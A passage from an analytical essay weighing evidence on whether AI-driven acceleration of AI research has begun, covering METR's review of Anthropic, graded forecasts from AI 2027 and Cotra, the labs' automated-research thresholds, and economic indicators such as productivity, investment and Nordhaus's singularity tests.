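Cotra takes the opposite view of what METR found at Anthropic. She argues that if AI already lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI will speed them up further, and that speed will help them build still better AI. If the acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A made-up example shows how one doubling could lead there so quickly. Suppose AI now improves at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. At the current pace, that takes six months. The next doubling takes three months, the one after that about six weeks, and infinitely many fit into a single year. But if ideas get harder to find, each doubling may require more progress than the one before. If it requires twice as much each time, every doubling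 takes six months, which is still very fast, but there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. If it requires three times as much, the doublings take 6, 9 and then 13.5 months. The pace at Anthropic has doubled only once, which fits all three cases equally well. Cotra's conclusion follows if her condition holds, but a single doubling is weak evidence that it does.

According to Lorica, METR's team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR saw far more of the relevant data than any other outsider, so its finding deserves some weight. But the finding covers only a year, and a company in the left-hand column of the table on experiments might not notice a bottleneck until it had almost reached the limit.

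Davidson used METR's results to revise his view of each link in the loop. He now thinks the link from better models to more research labour is much stronger, because a moderate rise in AI's abilities seems to have increased labour a lot. He also thinks it has become a little easier to turn research effort into better models, since reinforcement learning brought larger gains than he had expected.

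Davidson's view of how far extra labour increases research effort changed less. Some economists had argued that extra labour would hardly help unless compute also grew faster, and he thinks the doubled pace rules that out. A bottleneck that appears later is still plausible. Even his partial revision may go too far, because he assumed that compute growth hadn't accelerated. That holds for training compute, but Anthropic may have expanded its compute for *experiments* faster than before, as Tadepalli argues. If it did, its speed-up is weaker evidence that labour alone is enough. Davidson concluded that it "could go either way".

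The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more. Early in 2026 he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects automated AI research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards. One of his reasons is that AI has advanced quickly in areas where a computer can check the answers. This is a good argument for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making a program run faster, but a weaker one for the parts Lambert stresses, where a better score may not mean a better model.

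People who disagree about the loop can still make fairly close forecasts. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, but both consider it a serious possibility.

### The observation that would separate the two

If the speed-up sustains itself, AI progress should keep accelerating even when compute and staff grow no faster than before. If it was a one-time gain, or the feedback loop is too weak, progress should settle at a steady pace or slow down under the same conditions.

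For example, suppose Anthropic's compute keeps growing fourfold a year and its staff at its recent rate. A pace multiplier of 2 in 2026, 2.1 in 2027 and 2 in 2028 would indicate a one-time gain. Multipliers of 2, 3.5 and 7 would be strong evidence of a feedback loop. If compute began growing eightfold a year in 2027, the same rise would be much weaker evidence, since the extra chips could have caused it. Similarly, a slower pace would be only weak evidence against a loop if a chip shortage had slowed the growth of compute at the same time.

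Total compute isn't enough for this test, because a company could keep its total growing steadily while moving chips from customers to researchers, and outsiders would mistake the effect for self-improvement. They need to know how much compute goes to experiments, to running AI researchers, to training and to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of its own figures and plans to let several outside organisations monitor them. It has also sorted its research work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals.

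A year of further acceleration wouldn't settle the question. Even if r is below 1, research can speed up for a time while AI is taking over the last tasks that people do, because each one removes a bottleneck. These gains end once AI does nearly everything. A new invention could also raise the pace once, as reasoning models did. To settle it, the acceleration would have to continue through several doublings of software efficiency, preferably after AI had taken over most of the research.

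A company could get an earlier answer by giving one research team fixed staff and compute for a year and letting it use each new model as soon as it was ready. If the team's rate of discovery rose more with each new model, the loop would be strong even without extra chips. If the rate levelled off while the models kept improving, the bottleneck would be something other than the models.

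## Forecasts and company thresholds fixed in advance

The tests proposed so far will take years to produce results. But some forecasters published numerical forecasts before the evidence arrived, and some AI companies decided in advance what they would count as a dramatic acceleration. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check several of these claims.

### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027, with figures for several dates along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the figures for 2025 with what happened and expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

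| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. Its valuation then took about six months to rise by the amount the scenario had predicted for two months, about a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rose only 2.5 points from 72%, compared with the 13 points predicted.

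The pace averaged about 65% across all the quantities, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. In July 2026 they added newer data and raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

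Time horizons were harder to grade because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model the graph was supposed to show. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that was the prediction readers saw, but comparing the results with the corrected curve is a better test of the underlying model.

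The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numerical predictions. It correctly predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order food, that these would struggle to attract users, and that coding agents would meanwhile begin to change programmers' work. But descriptions are also easier to grade generously. For example, in the scenario, coding agents took instructions through the workplace chat program Slack, and the authors counted this as right in spirit although they didn't think it had happened much. For the numerical predictions, they published a spreadsheet showing how they resolved each one, so others can check those grades.

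*AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times in 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland each saw a 50% chance that an Automated Coder (AI that can do all of a company's coding) would exist by the dates below.

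| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the April change came from new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. According to the AI Futures Project, he also reduced the time horizon he expected an Automated Coder to need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate.

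Popper worried about changes like this one, made to a requirement after seeing the evidence. The change is acceptable by Lakatos's standard because it produced an earlier date that can turn out to be wrong.

By August the group had a method that didn't depend on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assumed that the extra speed AI gives programmers, meaning the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these inputs, the extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the Automated Coder level in May 2028.

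The current uplift is the weakest of these inputs. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's later study of developers, would delay the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by about a year. An uplift of 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported, would put the arrival in the autumn of 2027. Still, for each forecaster, all three of the group's methods gave similar dates, which its members found mildly encouraging.

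Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Their August models had implied a low probability of this. Even in Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was under 4%.

An event with a 4% chance happens one time in 25, so a single surprise doesn't prove that a model is bad. But if the 1.7 estimate is right, the forecast did poorly, with a Brier score of at least 0.92, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. That estimate relies on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI's share was 44%, as an adjustment for extra research chips suggested, its effect was only about 1.4, which would have surprised the forecasters much less.

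Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's figures and checking when these produced a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company could rely on AI alone for its research. Half of them did so by February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues all now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

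The February date deserves less trust than the others. It comes from a model that had just failed to predict a measurement, and it uses only the few simulations that happened to agree with that measurement. The authors looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

The new forecast is still a proper test. If 2027 ends without a SAR, that will count against everyone who signed the forecast, unless someone has deliberately slowed AI development by a substantial amount. A real pause would be easy to recognise, but the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether a company delaying a few releases was enough. It would help to decide now what counts as a substantial slowdown.

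### Ahead of the scenario and behind it

According to Lifland and colleagues, an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But three months earlier, they had found that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Both can be true, because the grades measure how far AI has come since April 2025, while the speed-up is in its current pace. Suppose a scenario has an index rising by 2 points a month for 18 months, 36 in total. If the real index rises by 1 point a month for a year and then by 2.5 points a month for six months, it gains 27 points. Progress so far is then 75% of what the scenario predicted, but the current pace is 25% faster than the scenario's.

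The scenario may also be wrong about how much a model of a given ability would help researchers. If models with lower scores are more useful to researchers than expected, AI can speed up research ahead of the scenario's schedule even though the models are behind it. The two findings also cover different things, since the grades combine benchmarks with revenue, valuations and computing power at several companies, while METR's figure describes how fast one company's models improved at well-specified tasks.

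METR's 80% may be too high. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that AI's uplift to software research was behind the scenario. They had come to think the uplift in early 2025 was lower than they had assumed, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about where the scenario had started. If METR's figure is right, AI's contribution must have grown very quickly to go from there to five months ahead in under a year. More benchmark scores won't settle whether it did, since a score doesn't show who or what produced the improvement.

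### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and ten months of the year remained. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

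Her mistake was mainly her choice of baseline. She started from the trend since 2019, in which horizons double a little less than twice a year. That trend gives just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised the figure slightly in case the recent trend was faster. On the tasks METR was using when she made her forecast, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would have grown to roughly 60 hours in about 13 months. Two weeks after her forecast, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days from its revised tasks, which would have given about 110 hours.

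METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, or one working week. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of her March guess, so she may have overcorrected. However, neither forecast can be scored precisely, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Kinniment and colleagues describe AI's research abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their update.

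Cotra had expected this problem, and she suspected that the measure might stop making sense. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on the one before. A project that takes one person a month is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. She compared such a project to a school mathematics test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks. If AI agents can do two-week tasks reliably and divide up longer projects, their horizon might suddenly have no clear limit. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, since working out how to split a six-month project might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a *team* needs instead.

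A forecaster can guard against this by naming a fallback. Cotra could have written that if METR's tasks became too easy, she would use the next set METR published or count the question as void.

### Altman's dated predictions

*The Gentle Singularity* assigned one development to each of three years. The first was hardly a prediction, since Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents capable of real cognitive work had already arrived that year. He was right about programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September. Agents for everyday errands were much less successful.

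He thought systems that could figure out novel insights were likely in 2026, and the mathematical results of that year show he was right. The prediction wasn't obvious in mid-2025, when many people still maintained that AI could only recombine what it had read. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether a takeoff had begun in 2025, because someone who expected steady progress from the new reasoning models could have predicted the same thing.

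Altman's prediction for 2027, robots that can do tasks in the real world, remains open. Factory robots have done such tasks for decades, so he presumably meant robots that can handle many kinds of task in places that haven't been set up for them. He would need to say which tasks the robots must do, and how well, before anyone could show that the prediction was wrong.

### The thresholds that AI companies have set

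Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on the dangers of more capable models, and all three policies include a threshold for AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research. The companies wrote these thresholds to trigger precautions, but the thresholds are also useful for testing claims about takeoff because each company had to decide in advance what it would count as a dramatic change.

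Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
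- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", so that if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

A footnote defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the company would have made in two. For example, if Anthropic normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, the two together count as a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic improvement in one.

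The new pace must be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. The second is the pace it would expect now without AI's contribution, which prevents the company from crediting AI with the effect of extra chips. If new data centres alone would have raised the pace to 1.5 times its old level, the threshold rises to 3 times that level.

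The second condition also requires more than fast AI progress, because AI has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration and the acceleration has to seem likely to continue. A company that meets both conditions has in effect made a hedged takeoff claim, since "plausible" and "seems likely" are weaker than "is".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level requires either an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist, or several months in which models improve by a generation (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

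The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates automation from acceleration. The automation threshold is AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost, and the acceleration threshold is AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate.

| Policy | AI could replace | Progress has sped up |
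|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers | Twofold, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A research scientist, at a superhuman level | Fivefold, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any team working on improving AI | "Substantially" |

METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would fall just short of the first of these speed-ups and far short of the second. Whether it met the third would depend on what Google DeepMind considers substantial. If all three companies measured the same pace, one could truthfully report that it had crossed its threshold and another that it was far below its own.

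### Anthropic from August to November 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR also asked for measurements that would give earlier warning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

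The August report covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's progress by less than a factor of 2 and so had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also keeping for its own use a model more powerful than its best public one.

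That model shows how much the choice of measure matters. It scored 1.5 points higher on AECI, the company's index of general ability, which is about a month's progress. On a test of how well AI can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the best public model at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suspects that the company hadn't tried to give it broad skills because it was meant for internal work. Such a model would hardly register on a threshold based on general ability, even though it might speed up research considerably.

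METR read a private version of the August report and published its review on 5 November. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

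The statement that the factor was less than 2 was therefore arithmetically correct but misleading, because readers might imagine a figure like 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

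Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company in the United States to file a document describing its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
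- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing overall, and not on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

A day before the last filing, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That is compatible with the statement in the filing, which is about where the company's research is heading and not about a particular model. The filing's statement appeared as a revised paragraph in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

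On 6 November, before the determination, Cotra argued from the evidence in METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is defensible, but the uncertainty range around METR's estimate of 1.9 extends well above and below 2, so nobody could have told from those scores alone whether the threshold had been met. Its second condition was easier to satisfy because it requires only that the explanation be plausible.

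Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans include ambitious security research, more thorough tests of its models' alignment, outside review of its risk reports, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would check for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy also recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, such as security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, but Anthropic says it can't commit to these by itself.

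In his discussion of the August report, Mowshowitz had doubted that companies treat such thresholds as binding. He expected a company to change a threshold if its model crossed it harmlessly, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if its model fell just short but was plainly dangerous. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when this seems unnecessary, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the threshold shouldn't apply to it. In November, Anthropic chose the cautious option and declared the threshold met when it could have waited for clearer evidence.

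### What "observe or expect" does to the test

A company has a good reason to act before it has proof that progress has sped up. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January. If the company finishes a new model every three months and needs three of them to tell a new trend from a lucky result, it can't be sure until October. By then it has made as much progress in nine months as it would have made in 18 at the old pace. If it then needs another six months to build better security, that security won't be ready until the following April, when its models will have advanced by two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace.

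Being unprepared for a real acceleration would also do more harm than preparing for one that never comes. Suppose the loss from preparing is 1 unit and the loss from being unprepared for a real acceleration is 20. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an acceleration is above 5%, since 5% of 20 is 1. A company that followed this rule would often prepare for an acceleration that never came, but it would still be acting sensibly.

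For the same reason, Anthropic's decision to prepare would be poor evidence that an acceleration was under way. The company hasn't said how likely a doubling has to be before it "expects" one. In ordinary speech the word means more likely than not, but a cautious safety team might use it for a much lower probability.

Basing the threshold on what the company expects also makes it harder to test. If the pace is only 1.3 times its earlier level, an auditor with the right data could show that a claim that it has *already* doubled is false. But the company could still truthfully say that it *expects* a doubling, even if the pace hasn't increased at all. Later results could show that the expectation was mistaken only if it came with a date, and Anthropic's filing doesn't give a date, the size of the acceleration or any indication of which future models it means. Outsiders can't reconstruct the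 forecast either. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts of how future models will perform.

OpenAI avoids this problem by requiring progress to have run at five times the old pace for several months, which is far easier to check. But by the time a company met this threshold, it would already have made well over a year's worth of progress at the old pace. OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning.

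Anthropic could keep its early warning and still make a testable claim, but it would have to report "expected" and "observed" acceleration separately and attach a forecast to the expected acceleration. For example, it could state a 70% chance that its pace between November 2026 and November 2027 will be at least twice the baseline, name the index it will use to measure that pace, and give METR the details it doesn't want competitors to see. If the pace then turned out to be 1.4 times the baseline, the company would have been wrong about the acceleration, though it would still have been right to take precautions.

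## What would show that a takeoff is complete

The World Health Organization began its intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967 and declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after more than two years of searching found no new natural cases. The campaign against polio began in 1988 with the goal of eradication by 2000. It has cut cases by more than 99%, but the virus still circulates.

An AI takeoff could begin and never finish. Companies might run out of money for chips, governments might intervene, or AI might not speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Even conclusive evidence that a takeoff has begun therefore can't show that it is complete. Anyone who says it is complete has to say what endpoint it has reached and how others could tell.

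Claims of completion are easier to refute. When Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, he implied that AI could beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a handful of ordinary tasks that it does badly would count heavily against his claim. Hong found such tasks by trying the best public models on Epoch AI's everyday work. A company might have a much better model that it hasn't released, but Musk gave no evidence of one.

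### What happens if the people leave

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks what would happen to a sector's output if nobody could work in it any more. So far, in every major sector, output would stop. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but without farmers the tractors would stand still and everyone would starve. Cotra describes three stages at which this changes:

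- *Adequacy*: machines can keep some output going by themselves, however slowly.
- *Parity*: losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached this stage, because a human partner costs a chess program time and money and adds nothing.

She applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, the machines in them and the power stations that run everything. That gives six milestones. She chose these two areas because she expects them to set the pace for all the others.

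Cotra counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary" and points out that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing definitions can easily double or triple the expected wait.

Suppose a company's models improve by 20 points a year when people and AI work together, and would improve by 8 points a year if the people had no AI. The milestone it has reached depends on what the AI could do alone:

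| AI working alone | Milestone reached |
|---|---|
| 0 points a year | None |
| 1 point | Adequacy |
| 9 points | Parity, because people alone manage 8 |
| 16 points | Cotra's full automation |
| 21 points | Supremacy |

At 9 points, the company could truthfully say that AI mattered more to its research than its staff did, even though firing the staff would cut its progress by more than half.

The more AI speeds up progress, the smaller the share of the pace it would have to sustain without people to reach parity. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures, taking the AI away would cut the pace to 59% of its current level. To reach parity, AI would have to sustain more than 59% of the current pace without people. If AI one day makes progress ten times as fast, it would have to sustain only a tenth of the pace at that time.

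In April 2026 Cotra thought AI agents had not even reached adequacy in AI research. If they had to replace all the humans, she expected they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity could follow a couple of years later. The models have improved since April, but in the autumn METR found that AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training.

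AI systems could easily reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to systems that could barely manage it. A company could test for adequacy by giving a team of agents a small share of its chips and no human help. The trial would have to last for months, because at first the agents could finish experiments that people had already planned, which wouldn't show whether they can decide what to research next.

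Even supremacy in AI research would leave the company dependent on the people who make its chips and generate its electricity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software, and how much goes to workers, counting every supplier. Suppose a $1,000 computer contains $500 of parts, and the firm that assembles it pays $200 in wages and keeps $300 for its owners. If the parts makers also pay $200 in wages and $300 to their owners, capital's share is 60%. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage. In the US data, the share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign that AI production is moving towards doing without people.

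### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether advances in computing and AI would push economic growth past a threshold after which it rises rapidly. He set the threshold at 20% a year, which would double output in just under four years, almost exactly the pace in Christiano's test.

Nordhaus expected such growth only if machines and software, which economists call capital, can easily replace workers. As computers get cheaper, firms would then spend more and more of their money on them. Eventually output would depend almost entirely on capital, and the economy can build more capital much faster than it can raise more workers. If capital is a poor replacement for workers, the shortage of workers holds growth back however cheap computers become. From this theory he derived six tests:

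| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces workers easily | Ambiguous |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | No, its growth was slowing |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, but it would take about a century to get there |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | No, it was falling slowly relative to output |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, but it would take more than a century |
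| Official statistics miss a lot of productivity growth | No sign of this outside the computing industries |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and rely on strong assumptions about how technology changes the economy. The two estimates of a century or more are especially weak evidence because they assume that the old trends will continue, and a takeoff would break those trends.

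The Stanford lab has updated the exercise with 12 indicators for the United States. It kept three of Nordhaus's tests and dropped the others, two because they are hard to measure and the ratio of capital to output because a takeoff could push it either way. Companies preparing for automation might build up capital before output rises, which would raise the ratio, but once machines do most of the work, each machine might produce more and more, which would lower it. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of an economic transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

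The lab uses data from before 2020 to simulate how each indicator might have moved by chance. A result counts as mild evidence if it is higher than 80% of the simulations and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95%. Six of the 12 indicators met one of those thresholds, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But the simulations start from each indicator's level in 2010 and assume no upward trend after that, so a share that has been rising steadily since the 1990s can count as strong evidence without rising any faster than before.

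Both strong indicators fit that description. Capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research are each continuing a long-running upward trend, as they would if AI were merely continuing to progress. The three direct measures of growth (output, output per hour, and efficiency in using both labour and capital) are all neutral.

Interest rates after inflation were also rated neutral in an earlier version, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab called the Takeoff Tracker, but are now rated as mild evidence. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. But governments with large debts can also push rates up by borrowing, which makes this indicator hard to interpret.

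### Growth, productivity and investment in 2026

*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027. War in the Middle East had kept oil above $100 a barrel, and AI investment offset much of the damage. AI may therefore be adding more to growth than the total shows, but no oil shock is large enough to hide growth near 20%.

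*IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports the IMF's view that growth is moving towards countries that gain from AI spending and away from those that suffer most from the war. Only 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. AI is changing where growth happens, which can't be seen in a world total.

Most of this effect comes from building AI rather than using it. Building a data centre adds to a country's output even if the AI inside turns out to be useless. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related spending produced roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025.

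The spending shows what investors expect. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports estimates that the five largest data-centre companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The economists who made these estimates also modelled how big a boom would justify that much investment. In their model, average growth rises from 2% to 7% in scenarios where productivity jumps around 2029 or 2030. That would be extraordinary but still well short of Nordhaus's boundary. Investors can also be wrong. Adrian and Gourinchas (2026) note in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* that the share of US output going into information technology is at its highest since 2001, when the dot-com boom was collapsing.

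If people are using AI to get more done, productivity (output per hour of work) should rise. Revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) show that US businesses outside farming produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

| Period | US productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
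| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.3% |
| Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing noticeably faster than in the 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since the Second World War. Quarterly figures vary a lot. Optimists can point to the third quarter, when productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but the preliminary release had put that rate at 3.6%. The revision also raised the yearly figure from the 2.1% reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

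Economists had already disagreed about AI's effect on productivity in 2025. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026) in February, argued that AI was contributing a lot to productivity because technology firms were producing more with fewer staff. The Nightly estimated that productivity across the economy had grown by about 1.9%, slightly below average, and added that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. Both could be right, since technology firms are a small part of the economy and could become much more efficient without raising overall productivity much.

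The International Monetary Fund takes a similar view, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) ("IMF slightly raises global growth forecast as AI investment supports economic resilience") in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报. Some studies find that AI makes particular tasks much faster, but the effect on whole economies looks limited so far. If AI's benefits come sooner and are larger than expected, the fund calculates that world output would be 0.6% higher in 2029. Spread over three years, that is an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, while Davidson's measure of economic takeoff doesn't start until growth reaches 5%.

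### Mathematics and the physical world

Mathematics gives a very different picture of scientific progress. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by more than anyone had in decades. A proof is finished once a person or a program such as Lean has checked every step, so mathematics can progress as fast as people and AI can reason.

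By Cotra's standard, the takeoff isn't complete even in mathematics. If all the mathematicians left, AI could probably keep proving things, which would count as adequacy. It's less clear that AI would keep producing mathematics anybody wanted, because people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies for the November results. Still, mathematics may well be the first science to reach parity, and it would be a mistake to dismiss its results just because they don't raise output.

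Other sciences have to wait for physical experiments and trials. Clark told his audience in Bangkok that drugs designed largely by AI were already in trials. Suppose a drug takes five years to find and test in the laboratory, then seven more for human trials and approval. If AI did the first part instantly, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of twelve, only 1.7 times as fast.

AI could have a much bigger effect on how many new drugs are approved. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail. If AI could pick candidates that succeeded half the time, the same number of candidates would yield five times as many new drugs. Success rates in early trials would rise several years before approvals did, so they are a good place to look for a takeoff in medicine.

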